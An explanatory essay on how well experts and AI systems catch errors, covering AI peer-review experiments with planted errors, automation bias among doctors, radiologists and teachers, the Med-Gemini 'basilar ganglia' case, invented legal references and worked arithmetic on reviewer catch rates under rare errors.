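A recent project by Axiom Math, an AI company, gives some idea of how long an error lasts in a literature that specialists have read for decades, which short arguments in a survey can't show. Groups are the objects mathematicians use to describe symmetry, and the classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of all the finite ones. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) puts the original proof at about 15,000 pages, in more than 500 articles by around 100 mathematicians. In October 2026 the company released a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each logical step. Dozens of AI agents, directed by Axiom's staff, produced this version in 24 days.

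The work exposed errors in the published arguments. Axiom describes most of them as minor, while the Chinese outlet Huxiu counts 34 serious logical discrepancies (*AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩*, 2026). Even on the higher estimate, that is about one for every 440 pages.

One error affected a central result, the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Huxiu reports that John Walter's 1986 proof depends on a claim that has a specific counterexample. Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the proof was wrong but the theorem is true. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues proved the theorem by a different method in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

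The specialists who relied on the theorem for forty years were therefore right about the result, but they hadn't publicly corrected a false step in its proof. An expert's sense of what is true in her field, even if very good, may not warn her about a bad argument for a true result. If anything, her confidence in the conclusion makes her less likely to test the steps. This is harmless for most purposes, but a reviewer who has to vouch for each claim in a document can't rely on the conclusion being right.

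Nobody knows how many group theorists closely read the flawed step in Walter's proof, so it can't be treated as a test that they all failed. A specialist may have noticed the problem, seen how to get around it and never published the correction. Weber and Mejía-Ramos reported in 2011 that mathematicians judge some published proofs partly by who else has read them. If each reader assumes that earlier readers checked the details, very few people may check them even when many read the paper.

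Specialists do find errors in the literature on the classification of finite simple groups by reading it. Capdeboscq, Gorenstein and colleagues maintain *Errata for The Classification of the Finite Simple Groups*, a file of corrections to a rewritten proof in several volumes. The 2022 version thanks 18 people for finding errors, among them John Thompson, who won a Fields Medal for his part in the original proof. The first few entries correct references to books. Readers found these errors even though they do not threaten the proof, which suggests that some people were reading very carefully.

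A gap in a well-known economics result seems to have survived because of its author's reputation. In 2026 Axiom's software flagged an assumption that Robert Aumann had stated but not proved in a 1976 theorem. Scott Kominers, an economist who had taught the theorem at Harvard dozens of times, called his colleagues. According to QOSHE's *Economists have been teaching a broken proof for 50 years* (2026), a copy of a Fortune article, they told him the assumption made sense and Aumann would have known it was true.

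### AI reviewers on planted errors

Several teams have recently given AI systems the kind of test that Godlee and Schroter gave to people. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted ten errors in each of ten psychology papers. The models caught almost everything in his first attempt, so he made the errors subtler, partly by deleting information from the papers. He then tested versions of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini and two commercial reviewing tools. The best system, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, caught 71 of the 100 errors, and the worst caught 30.

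Different systems caught different errors. Together, the general-purpose models found 91 of the 100, and adding the two commercial tools raised the total to 93. Running the same model three times did not find more errors. Pooling therefore helps when the reviewers differ, but these systems were not fully independent. Eleven independent reviewers with the same individual scores would almost certainly have caught all 100 errors between them.

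The seven errors that no system caught were all omissions. From one paper, for example, Litvak had removed the statement that the researchers reported all their measures and exclusions, along with the details of their preregistration, the plan they had filed in advance. Without these, a reader can't rule out that they tried several analyses and published the one that worked. An omission leaves no wrong words on the page, so to notice it, a reader has to know what the paper should contain and check that it is there. Litvak believes that a careful reviewer would have asked about unreported measures.

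No human reviewed the same papers, so we don't know how many of the planted errors human reviewers would have caught. GPT-5.5's 71 percent can't be compared directly with the 29 to 33 percent at the BMJ, because the papers, fields and errors were all different. GPT-5.5 also didn't have to fit reviewing around a job, as human reviewers do. It made 512 comments on the ten papers, more than 50 on each, and the comments identified 71 of the planted errors. No human reviewer writes that much, and an author who received it might not read it all.

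Litvak did not measure how many of the other comments were wrong. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) measured false alarms by also giving the AI systems clean copies of the papers. The study used 15 recent papers in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning, and planted 357 errors at three levels of severity. The subtle ones included a flipped sign on a minor term in an equation and a number in the abstract that differed from the body in the second decimal place. These are much closer to plausible errors than anything in the medical trials. The strongest three systems caught between 57 and 73 percent of them.

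Zubeldia and colleagues' own reviewing system, Skepthical, caught 71 percent of the errors in astrophysics and 77 percent in machine learning, across all severities. GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions caught 61 and 81 percent, respectively. No human reviewers read these papers for comparison either. The researchers tested something like Greenhalgh's explanation by checking whether a blatant error in a paper made a system less likely to report a subtle one, and found no measurable effect.

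#### Instructions and looking things up

How the systems reviewed a paper depended heavily on their instructions. Zubeldia and colleagues ran Claude Code, an AI agent that can run programs and download papers, first with a single sentence asking for a referee report and then with a long list of things to check. In astrophysics it caught 29 percent of the errors with the short instruction and 61 percent with the long one. With the long instruction, it wrote and ran 21 scripts to check calculations instead of just reading the paper and replying.

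Even with the long instructions, Claude Code never downloaded the cited works, and in astrophysics it caught only 27 percent of the planted misrepresentations of them. Skepthical, which must fetch and read each cited paper, caught 47 percent. In machine learning the forced lookup gave no advantage. Zubeldia and colleagues think this is because the models already knew that literature well enough to recognise many of the errors.

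The same pattern may hold for human experts, who also choose between relying on memory and opening the source. If it does, looking things up would help most at the edges of an expert's field. But human readers are also prone to knowledge neglect, the failure to apply what they already know, so they could gain from looking things up even on topics they know well.

Weaker models also do better when told to verify. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, inserted 145 errors into 55 machine-learning manuscripts and gave them to two older open-weight models. The models caught 12 percent of the errors with an ordinary request for a review and 22 percent when one extra sentence told them to cross-check the numbers and figures. Neither model caught a reversed trend, such as a statement that accuracy falls with depth when the tables show it rising. Human reviewers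 had given the original manuscripts much lower scores than the models did, but those reviewers never saw the versions with errors.

Human reviewers may also do better when asked to judge less at once. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that they assess each criterion less well when they have to judge several together. A typical journal asks its reviewers about originality, importance, clarity and soundness in a single report. Xi and colleagues asked models only to look for errors that would invalidate a paper's main claims. In 713 tests, the best model, GPT-5, located 39 percent of the errors when it could name ten suspect passages and 19 percent when it could name three. These errors were different from Litvak's, so the gap between GPT-5's 39 percent and GPT-5.5's 71 percent doesn't measure how far the models improved.

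#### False alarms

Most of the systems that Zubeldia and colleagues tested raised few clearly wrong objections to the clean copies. Skepthical made 106 objections to the 15 astrophysics papers, and an automated panel of judges considered three of them (2.8 percent) false. In machine learning, the panel considered four of 99 objections false. The share was below 10 percent for most of the other systems.

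This figure is the share of a reviewer's objections that are wrong, not the false alarm rate that goes into d′. It is arguably more useful to someone who has to follow up the reviews. The judges were themselves AI models with some help from calculation software. A human checked their work on only one paper, and only for the planted errors, not the false alarms.

The average also obscures how often the mathematical objections were wrong. The panel judged 30 percent of them false in astrophysics and 67 percent in machine learning, compared with 3 percent of the general objections. A reader who can't do the mathematics can't tell which mathematical objections to ignore.

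## Professionals reviewing AI output

A doctor who signs an AI-drafted note can miss an error in it for the same reasons that people fail to notice when a question about the Ark names Moses instead of Noah. She can also notice that something looks off but let it stand because she trusts the software. Psychologists call this second failure automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence that one has or could easily get. Expertise may help more with one of these failures than with the other.

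Some experiments ask people to check running prose, and others show them a score or a recommendation. The difference matters because only prose can produce a semantic illusion in the strict sense, where a reader misses a wrong word because the rest of the sentence fits. Most experiments on AI output use scores and recommendations, probably because researchers can put errors into those more easily.

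### Where experience helped

The clearest example of experience protecting reviewers comes from a small experiment in Ankara. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents 15 invented breast cases in writing. Each case had an error-free description of the patient and the scan findings, followed by an AI's estimate of the cancer risk and a line interpreting it. The estimate was sensible in one version of each case and wrong in another, and each resident saw only one version. The residents then chose what to do next, such as a biopsy or a routine check a year later.

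The ten residents in their first three years chose the right course 77.3 percent of the time when the estimate was sensible and 45.3 percent when it was wrong. In the cancer cases, their accuracy fell from 92 to 48 percent. The other ten, who were in their last two years and had completed a rotation in breast imaging, scored 90.7 percent with sensible estimates and 89.3 percent with wrong ones, a difference of one answer in 75.

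The wrong estimates were 33 to 80 percentage points away from the sensible ones, so anyone who knew the subject could easily see the errors. They were closer to putting Nixon on the Ark, which readers notice, than to putting Moses there, which readers often miss. Advanced residents typically rated their confidence in a wrong estimate at 1 out of 5, and early residents at 3.

The experiment did not test the residents' knowledge or have them judge the cases without an AI estimate. Early residents put only 44 percent of the cancers in the right category even when the estimate was sensible, so many of them probably followed the AI because they didn't know better. The experiment shows that training reduces this kind of ignorance, but it provides little evidence about whether a trained reader would catch an estimate that was only slightly wrong. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues think training level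 alone is unlikely to be a sufficient safeguard.

#### One invented splint

Song, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, had six emergency physicians in Seoul write discharge notes for 50 past patients by hand. After an hour's break, the physicians produced notes for the same patients by editing drafts from a language model. The researchers found one invented detail in the drafts, a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five physicians deleted it, and the least experienced one left it in.

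This evidence comes from one error and six readers. If experience made no difference and one of the six missed the invented detail, there would still be a one-in-six chance that it was the least experienced reader. Physicians also can't determine from medical knowledge whether a particular patient got a splint; they need the record. They had written up the same patients earlier that day, so the five who caught the error may have remembered the case, or they may have checked the record more consistently.

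Most of the physicians stayed close to the drafts, and their median time per note fell from 69.5 seconds to 32, which is too short to check each claim against the record. Three other emergency physicians rated all the notes without knowing their source. The drafts scored 4.45 out of 5 for correctness before editing and 4.38 afterwards, while the handwritten notes scored 4.20. The raters agreed only loosely about correctness, so the small drop after editing may mean little, but the edits didn't make the drafts look more accurate.

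The drafts also left something out in six cases. Song and colleagues found that 21 of 36 handwritten physician notes omitted the same items, and they infer that the items weren't critical to safety. This may be right, but physicians are also unlikely to notice when a draft lacks an item that most of them don't think to write down.

#### Who corrected the dictated notes

Research on dictation seems to provide much stronger evidence that doctors catch errors. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of software that turns consultations into clinical notes, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. The figures come from *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018), which followed 217 notes that doctors at two American health organisations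 had dictated in 2016. These percentages are the share of notes with at least one error that could plausibly affect a patient's care.

Doctors made only a small share of the corrections. Speech recognition software transcribed 217 dictated notes, and 138 of the transcripts contained a clinically significant error. After professional transcriptionists edited the text, 32 notes still had such an error. After the doctors who had dictated the notes reviewed and signed them, 17 did. The total number of these errors fell from 468 to 41 after the transcriptionists' edits and to 21 after the doctors' review.

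The transcriptionists removed about nine in ten errors, and the doctors removed about half of the rest. This doesn't prove that the transcriptionists read more carefully, because they got the easy errors. For example, the software had turned "follow up in 3 to 5 d" into "neck veins are evaluated", which a reader could question without medical training. Most of the nonsense was gone by the time the doctors saw the text. They also signed it a median of almost a day after it came back to them, when they may no longer have remembered exactly what they had said.

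Everybody missed one error. A doctor had prescribed oxycodone, an opioid painkiller, every four hours as needed for pain, but the signed note left out "as needed". Without those words, it is still an ordinary prescription that would not strike an experienced reader as odd.

Even people whose only task was to find errors missed some. Two annotators, a computational linguist and a medical student, independently marked the errors in a sample of 33 notes. Each missed about 22 percent of the errors the other marked, although most of the errors that only one noticed were trivial.

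Newer software writes the note itself instead of transcribing speech, so its errors come in fluent sentences. O'Kane and colleagues cite research in which 1.47 percent of the sentences in AI-written notes contained invented information, and 44 percent of these inventions were serious enough to change a patient's diagnosis or treatment. That is about one serious invention in every 155 sentences, or one in roughly every eight notes if each note is 20 sentences long. In the same research, 3.45 percent of the sentences in the transcripts contained clinically relevant information that the notes omitted, and O'Kane and colleagues think omissions may be particularly difficult to spot.

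Zhou and colleagues show that doctors who know both the subject and the patient still sign their own text with about half of the errors that remained after someone else edited it. The study did not compare experienced doctors with beginners, so it can't show that experience helps.

### Where experience helped less, or not at all

Radiologists in an older experiment did much worse than the advanced residents in Ankara, even though some of them had far more experience. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists graded mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, which runs from clearly normal to very probably cancer. Each image came with a grade that the radiologists believed an AI had suggested, so they were checking a score against an image rather than reading prose.

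The table shows how often each group gave the right grade, with the Ankara residents' grades for comparison. (The Ankara figures are more lenient, because a grade counted as right if it fell in the correct one of three bands.)

| Readers | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Dratsch, inexperienced radiologists | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Dratsch, moderately experienced radiologists | 81.3% | 24.8% |
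| Dratsch, very experienced radiologists | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Ankara, early residents | 57.3% | 38.7% |
| Ankara, advanced residents | 88.0% | 85.3% |

The most experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions about twice as often as the others, but even their accuracy fell by 37 percentage points.

The difference from Ankara probably comes more from the task than from the people. The Ankara residents read a description of the findings, and matching a described finding to a grade largely takes textbook knowledge. The radiologists had to interpret the image themselves. Neighbouring grades can be hard to tell apart, so a suggestion can sway an undecided reader. If this is right, experience protects professionals best when the evidence clearly contradicts the AI, and least on the judgment calls that organisations most want them to make.

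Wrong suggestions were also far more common in these experiments than one would hope for in a working system. In practice, radiologists can do better with AI than without it. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) reviews a Swedish trial of 105,934 women in which AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, while standard reading by two radiologists found 5.0. The two methods were equally good at clearing women who didn't have cancer. Automation bias makes professionals less accurate on the cases the machine gets wrong, but AI can still be worth using if these are few.

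#### Checking scores under instruction

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) had 12 people with teaching experience rate 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. The raters then saw an AI's score and written rationale for each quality, said how far they agreed, and could change their own score. The researchers had told them that the assistant could be wrong and that they should verify its scores, but not that 26 of the scores were planted errors, each at least two points away from the AI's actual score.

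The raters tended to agree less with the planted scores. Dong and colleagues put the raters' performance at 0.77 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This means the raters would agree less with a randomly chosen planted score than with a randomly chosen sound one 77 percent of the time. On the usual bell-curve assumptions, that is a d′ of about 1.0, well below the d′ of Kamas and colleagues' students on questions about Noah.

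Conditions were favourable in two ways. The raters had already formed an opinion of each video before they saw the AI's, and the researchers had dropped any planted error that required knowledge from outside the video. Dropping those errors made the test fair, but it also meant that subject expertise could hardly matter. The AI's comments did bring the raters' own scores closer to the reference scores, reducing the average gap from 0.87 points to 0.73. This improvement covers only the scores the researchers had not altered, and the person who set the reference scores had also seen the AI's comments.

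#### Teachers who could see the right answer

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports the largest experiment on professionals and AI scores, which involved 1,339 Greek schoolteachers. Each teacher saw a pupil's exercise in their own subject, marked 5 out of 10, with a list stating which of the five answers were right. For some teachers, four answers were right, so the fair mark was 8 and the 5 was too harsh. For others, only one was right, so the fair mark was 2 and the 5 was too generous. Half of the teachers read that a colleague had given the mark, and half that an AI had. The teachers then gave their own mark.

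When the mark was too harsh, teachers ended up an average of 1.39 points from the fair mark if they thought a colleague had given it. If they thought an AI had given it, the gap was 1.59 points, which is 0.20 points or 14 percent larger. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimate that the AI label widened the gap by 0.30 points, or 22 percent. When the mark was too generous, the label made no detectable difference.

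Teaching experience did not significantly change the effect of the AI label. The effect was clearest among teachers under 51, those with a master's degree or doctorate, those in the humanities and those who considered themselves good with technology. Some of these comparisons are uncertain because the groups' estimates overlap. But extra education did not protect teachers from the effect, and the results don't support the idea that people who are comfortable with technology oversee it better.

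The list of right and wrong answers let teachers work out the fair mark with simple arithmetic, although the paper's title suggests that they missed the errors. Presumably, most teachers who left a harsh mark low either saw that four of five answers were right and respected the mark anyway, or gave some answers less weight than the researchers did. The experiment therefore measures how readily teachers defer (their criterion) rather than how well they detect errors (their sensitivity).

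It is unclear why a harsh AI should command more deference than a harsh colleague. Goulas and colleagues argue that harshness made the AI seem competent. In their data, however, teachers rated the AI as less able than a colleague whether the mark was harsh or generous, although the gap was smaller when it was harsh. The teachers also gave these ratings after giving their own marks, so they may have been justifying those marks.

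#### Doctors with nothing to go on

General professional training seems to offer no protection when the expert knows nothing specific about the case. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) asked doctors to treat 60 imaginary patients with an invented syndrome. An AI had supposedly classified half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as barely sensitive. The doctors decided whether to give each patient the drug, then saw whether the patient recovered. The labels were worthless because the drug worked equally well in both groups, with 70 percent of treated patients recovering compared with 20 percent of untreated patients.

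The 105 doctors in this first experiment, who averaged 13 years of experience, gave the drug to 89 percent of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56 percent of the others. They then rated its effectiveness from 0 to 100. The right answer was 50 for both groups, but the doctors gave it 69.5 for the first group and 51 for the second. In a second experiment with 118 doctors, 70 percent of patients recovered with or without the drug, so the right answer was 0. The ratings were 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second.

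The averages suggest that the doctors went wrong by treating nearly all of the "highly sensitive" patients. In the first experiment, they treated only about half of the "barely sensitive" patients, so they could compare the treated with the untreated, and their ratings for this group were almost exactly right. They left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated. Their ratings for this group were close to the 70 percent recovery rate among treated patients, as if they had forgotten that some might have recovered anyway. The label could mislead the doctors without persuading them directly, because it led them to collect evidence that couldn't contradict it.

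This may not be automation bias in particular. Vinas and colleagues earlier found the same pattern in ordinary internet users, with labels that were not attributed to an AI. The researchers also chose an invented disease so that medical knowledge couldn't help. The experiment therefore tested how doctors reason from evidence. A cardiologist whose AI system misclassified her heart patients could also use her medical knowledge to question the result.

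#### Advice that lacks the right answer

Specialists reading AI advice in their own field seem to have less to gain from it, and perhaps less reason to rely on it. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked 28 doctors at four levels of seniority to each diagnose five patients with rare blood diseases. The doctors gave a diagnosis unaided, then after seeing ten suggestions from ChatGPT-o1, and again after reading the model's reasoning. With the suggestions, doctors who weren't blood specialists improved enough to match the specialists, who didn't improve significantly.

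When the ten suggestions didn't include the right disease, the doctors' answers mostly stayed the same or got worse, and reading the model's reasoning didn't change this. Yu and colleagues conclude that wrong output often misleads doctors. Their analysis doesn't quite support this, because it groups answers that got worse with answers that didn't change, and a doctor who was wrong both before and after seeing a useless list hasn't been misled. The researchers also didn't report whether the specialists resisted bad lists better than the other doctors, which would be the most useful comparison here.

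The AI's reasoning gives a specialist more claims to test against what she knows, so reading it might have been expected to help. But it is also fluent prose that supports the conclusion she is supposed to question.

Professionals can also reject correct AI output. Sánchez cites a randomized trial in which doctors working through written cases scored 76 percent with access to GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, although the model alone scored 92 percent. The doctors evidently kept to their own judgment when they would have scored higher by deferring to the model. Training in how AI works doesn't reliably stop professionals from rejecting correct output or accepting errors. In another trial Sánchez reviews, for example, wrong AI advice still misled doctors who had such training.

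Relying on AI may reduce reviewers' expertise over time. In one study that Sánchez cites, doctors who had begun using AI routinely in colonoscopies found precancerous growths in 22.4 percent of the examinations they did without it, down from 28.4 percent before they started using AI. Sánchez treats the drop as a signal from a single before-and-after comparison, and other changes over the same period could explain it.

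### The basilar ganglia

Medical journals tested their reviewers mostly with planted faults of method, and the experiments on AI advice mostly use wrong numbers. A real case from 2024 is much more like the Ark question. That May, Google researchers published *Advancing Multimodal Medical Capabilities of Gemini*, a paper on a group of medical AI models called Med-Gemini. One example in the paper was a model's report on a head scan, which described an "old left basilar ganglia infarct". An infarct is tissue that has died because its blood supply was blocked.

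A Google paper about its healthcare AI included the phrase "basilar ganglia," a body part that does not exist. The basal ganglia are a region deep in the brain that helps control movement, and the basilar artery supplies the brainstem with blood. According to The Verge's *Google's healthcare AI made up a body part* (2025), the paper had more than 50 authors, and medical professionals reviewed it before publication, but none of them caught the error. The phrase also appeared in Google's blog post about the paper.

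Bryan Moore, a neurologist who also works on AI, noticed the phrase and told Google. The company changed "basilar" to "basal" in its blog post without saying so, and employees told Moore it was a typo. After he criticised the edit in public, Google restored the model's original wording and added a caption to the post, *Advancing medical AI with Med-Gemini* (Corrado and Barral, 2024). The caption describes "basilar" as a common mis-transcription of "basal" that the model learned from its training data, and the report's meaning as unchanged. The paper itself still contained the error when The Verge published its article in August 2025.

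"Basilar ganglia" meets the conditions for partial matching with "basal ganglia". "Basilar" and "basal" look and sound alike, both are terms from brain anatomy, and strokes can affect either structure. "Infarct" also suggests an artery, which makes "basilar" fit better. A reader who knows the brain well needs only "left", "ganglia" and "infarct" to know what the sentence is about. This resembles the Armstrong illusion, with "ganglia" in the role of the shared surname.

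Google's blog post highlighted the example in green and presented it as a finding that the human radiologist had missed. Readers who checked it would have asked whether the scan showed an old infarct in that location, and it did.

In the same paper, an expert reader did catch many errors. A radiologist compared 92 of the model's head scan reports with the original reports and the scans. The radiologist judged that 53 percent would have led to the right care, and only 17 percent were as good as the original or better. Among the reports that would have led to the wrong care when the original would not, about half went wrong by describing something that wasn't there, such as bleeding or a cyst. A radiologist who can see the scan is well placed to catch such errors.

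Calling the "basilar ganglia" error a semantic illusion requires some guesswork. Nobody tested the authors' knowledge, though anyone with training in neurology or radiology would surely have passed, and nobody knows how many of the 50 read that example closely. The case also can't provide a catch rate, because news reports describe the specialist who caught the error, and nobody knows how many other neurologists read the paper and missed it.

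Experts also disagree about what kind of error it was. Michael Pencina, the chief data scientist at Duke Health, told The Verge he thought the model had much more likely made the term up than made a typo. Maulin Shah, who oversees medical information at the American hospital group Providence, called the error "super dangerous" because problems in the artery and in the basal ganglia typically need very different treatment. In effect, Google argues that any doctor would know what the model meant, much as people who answer "two" know which man the question meant.

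If Google's explanation is right, though, specialists would have repeatedly missed "basilar ganglia" before the model learned to write it. The phrase could only be a common mis-transcription in the training data if it had appeared in many reports, and in most hospitals a radiologist signs such reports. Zhou and colleagues' results make such oversights plausible, since 42 percent of the dictated notes still contained some error after the doctor had signed them.

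The Ankara paper itself contains a smaller example. To explain why the advanced residents resisted wrong estimates, Dusunceli Atman and colleagues write that experienced clinicians rely on "intuitive, pattern-recognition-based Type 2 thinking". In the theory they cite, intuitive thinking is Type 1, and Type 2 is slow and deliberate. The error remained in the published paper, which has six authors. It is easy to miss because the rest of the sentence makes the meaning clear.

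Shah told The Verge that software might expand a doctor's shorthand "ASA 325 mg qd" into a sentence telling the patient to take an aspirin every day. After seeing it do this correctly many times, he said, the doctor stops reading that part and won't notice if the software one day expands ASA as a standard anaesthesia assessment. Marsh and colleagues' point that readers catch fewer trick questions when these are rare applies here, because better software makes fewer errors.

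### Fluent translations and invented references

Translators were among the first professionals whose work shifted to correcting machine output. They had an unusual advantage as reviewers because they could compare the translation with the original text. In a 2019 study of Japanese translation students, Masaru Yamada found that they corrected a smaller share of the errors in the output of Google's neural system than in that of older software. The older software's errors were easier to notice because its sentences were clumsy, while the neural system's errors resembled a human translator's. The result shows how fluency hides errors, but because the participants were students, it leaves open how much a professional's experience would help.

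References that an AI has invented are a different problem, because even an expert may know nothing that contradicts them. In 2023 a New York lawyer, Steven Schwartz, helped prepare a brief in *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline, which cited six court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. He had practised for about 30 years, but mostly in state courts, and the case turned on an aviation treaty in federal court, so he was experienced without knowing much about the subject. The airline's lawyers exposed the made-up cases when they searched for them and couldn't find them. The judge fined Schwartz, a colleague and their firm $5,000.

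Lawyers kept filing invented references after the case became famous. Legal researcher Damien Charlotin's public database of court decisions about invented material listed several hundred by the end of 2025. Many involved people representing themselves, so the total overstates how often lawyers let such references through.

Conference reviewers, who are supposed to be experts on the papers they read, have let invented references through too. In January 2026 GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI text, reported at least 100 invented references in about 50 papers that the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had accepted for 2025. That is about 1% of the more than 4,800 papers accepted. This figure doesn't measure how well reviewers catch invented references, because nobody counted the rejected papers that contained them, and reviewers don't normally look up every reference.

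An invented reference typically combines a plausible title with the names of people who work on the subject, so it fits a specialist's knowledge better than a layperson's. A specialist may well realise that she has never seen the paper, but she then has to decide whether it doesn't exist or she missed it. In a field that publishes thousands of papers a year, it is usually more sensible to guess that she missed it. Atir's self-rated experts, who claimed to recognise terms she had invented, might not even notice that the paper was unfamiliar. Anyone could settle the matter in a minute by searching for the title, even with no knowledge of the field.

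## What expert review can and cannot guarantee

Peer reviewers at the BMJ reported about a third of the major errors in a paper, and the graduate students Cantor and Marsh tested caught about two thirds of the errors in questions about their own field. An organisation that has an expert check AI output before it reaches clients has to work out what rates like these mean for the documents it sends out.

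### What reviewers leave behind

Suppose an AI system drafts reports of 40 claims each, and 5 percent of the claims are wrong. (These numbers are invented, as are those in the other worked examples.) The average draft then contains two errors, and a reviewer who catches 60 percent of them leaves an average of 0.8 errors per draft.

If the errors are spread randomly across claims, 87 percent of the drafts contain at least one error, and 55 percent of the reports still do after review. The reviewer would have to catch about 97 percent of the errors to reduce that to 5 percent of reports. Even the transcriptionists who corrected dictated medical notes removed only about 90 percent of the serious errors.

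A second reviewer who also catches 60 percent of errors would cut the 0.8 errors left by the first reviewer to 0.32. That assumes the two reviewers miss errors independently, which experts in the same field probably don't. If the second reviewer catches only 20 percent of what the first one missed, 0.64 errors remain, so the second review removes only 0.16 errors, which is little for an expert's time.

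A second reviewer can catch a smaller share of errors than the first, even if they are diligent and don't defer to the first reviewer's judgment. Suppose a draft has two errors, a blatant one that every specialist catches and a plausible one that any given specialist catches one time in five. Each reviewer would catch an average of 60 percent of the errors in a fresh draft. But the first reviewer always removes the blatant error, so the second has only the plausible one left to find. Five such reviewers would leave an average of 0.33 errors, roughly what two would leave if each caught 60 percent of the remaining errors.

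Experts with the same training are likely to find the same errors hard to spot. Two cardiologists have learned the same facts about apixaban and warfarin and read the same kinds of sentences about INR targets. On the partial-matching account, a wrong word similar enough to the right one to get past one of them will usually get past the other. They may also share opinions that make the same false claims easy to accept. A pharmacist, or a clerk comparing the summary with the patient's record, would miss different errors. Pooling AI reviewers also worked best when the systems were different.

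### When errors become rare

People catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare, as Bottoms and colleagues found with Moses-type questions.

Psychologists who study visual search have also found that people miss more targets when targets are rare. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures, a task a little like screening luggage. The volunteers missed about 7 percent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and about 30 percent when only one picture in a hundred did.

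Even experts miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. In a 2013 study, Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe inserted mammograms into the ordinary workload of a breast-screening service, where very few women have cancer. The radiologists missed about 30 percent of the cancers in the added images. When radiologists read the same images in a session where half showed cancer, they missed about 12 percent.

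An earlier experiment seems to contradict this. David Gur and colleagues reported in 2003 that changing the share of abnormal chest images from 2 to 28 percent made no significant difference to radiologists' accuracy. But they measured sensitivity, meaning how well the radiologists could tell abnormal images from normal ones across all thresholds. Both results can be right if rarity mainly makes readers more reluctant to report a problem.

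The reviewer in the example shows how large that effect could be. Suppose she flags 5 percent of the correct claims as well as catching 60 percent of the errors, which gives a d′ of about 1.9. When one claim in 20 is wrong, the odds against any given claim being wrong are 19 to 1. When one in 100 is wrong, they are 99 to 1, so a vague doubt is much less likely to be justified. If she minds misses and false alarms as much as before, her best threshold rises by

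ln(99/19) ÷ d′ ≈ 1.65 ÷ 1.9 ≈ 0.87 standard deviations.

Her catch rate then falls from 60 to about 27 percent, and her false alarm rate falls from 5 percent to less than 1 percent. She misses more errors because she has adjusted sensibly to a text that is usually right, though she knows as much as before and is just as careful.

A better model can reduce the errors in each report while increasing the total. Suppose a new version gets only 1 percent of its claims wrong, and the reviewer's catch rate falls to 30 percent. The average report now goes out with 0.28 errors instead of 0.8, so anyone who orders a single report is better off. But if drafting is faster, the organisation may produce 100 reports in the time it used to take to produce 30, and the total number of errors would rise from 24 to 28.

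| | Old model | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in each draft | 2 | 0.4 |
| Catch rate | 60% | 30% |
| Errors left in each report | 0.8 | 0.28 |
| Reports | 30 | 100 |
| Errors left in total | 24 | 28 |
| Hours of review per error caught, at two hours a report | 1.7 | 17 |

From the 86th report on, the better model leaves more errors in circulation than the old one did. The change may still be worthwhile, because the other 70 reports may be useful and the error rate is far lower, at 28 in 4,000 claims compared with 24 in 1,200. The total matters most when a single error can do serious harm, as in a prescription.

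In the last row of the table, expert review reduces the errors in 100 reports from 40 to 28 and takes 200 hours. This is likely to cause arguments about budgets, because a reviewer who finds one error in about 17 hours looks expendable. Whether the review is worth the time depends on how much damage an error does, and an organisation that has never estimated this can't settle the question.

One remedy is to plant errors so that reviewers encounter them more often. Airport security systems do this by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of ordinary bags. In the example, a colleague who planted 1.6 errors in each draft would bring the error rate back to 5 percent. If the reviewer's catch rate then returned to 60 percent, each report would go out with an average of 0.16 real errors instead of 0.28. The reviewer would also raise more false alarms, and somebody would have to remove every planted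 error she missed.

This remedy works only if reviewers caught a smaller share of the errors because errors were rare. A better model's remaining errors may also be closer to the truth, and a more suspicious reader may still miss them.

Planting errors also measures the catch rate, which most organisations don't know, but a precise estimate requires a fair number of planted errors. A reviewer who catches six out of ten could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 26 to 88 percent, while catching 60 out of 100 narrows the range to roughly 50 to 70 percent.

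### Time, practice and the source

At two minutes a claim, looking up all 40 claims in a report takes 80 minutes. Thirty reports take a 40-hour week, and 100 take more than three weeks. A reviewer with only one week for 100 reports can look up 12 claims in each or read everything quickly and rely on her memory. People also become less vigilant when they are tired, interrupted or have a heavy caseload, as Sánchez notes, so the last reports of the week probably get a worse reading than the first.

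If she picks the 12 claims at random and never misses an error she looks up, she catches 30 percent of the errors, no more than she catches from memory with the better model. She does much better if she can pick the claims most likely to be wrong, but her doubts are a poor guide to plausible errors. She can avoid relying on them by choosing claims by type, such as every dose and every date.

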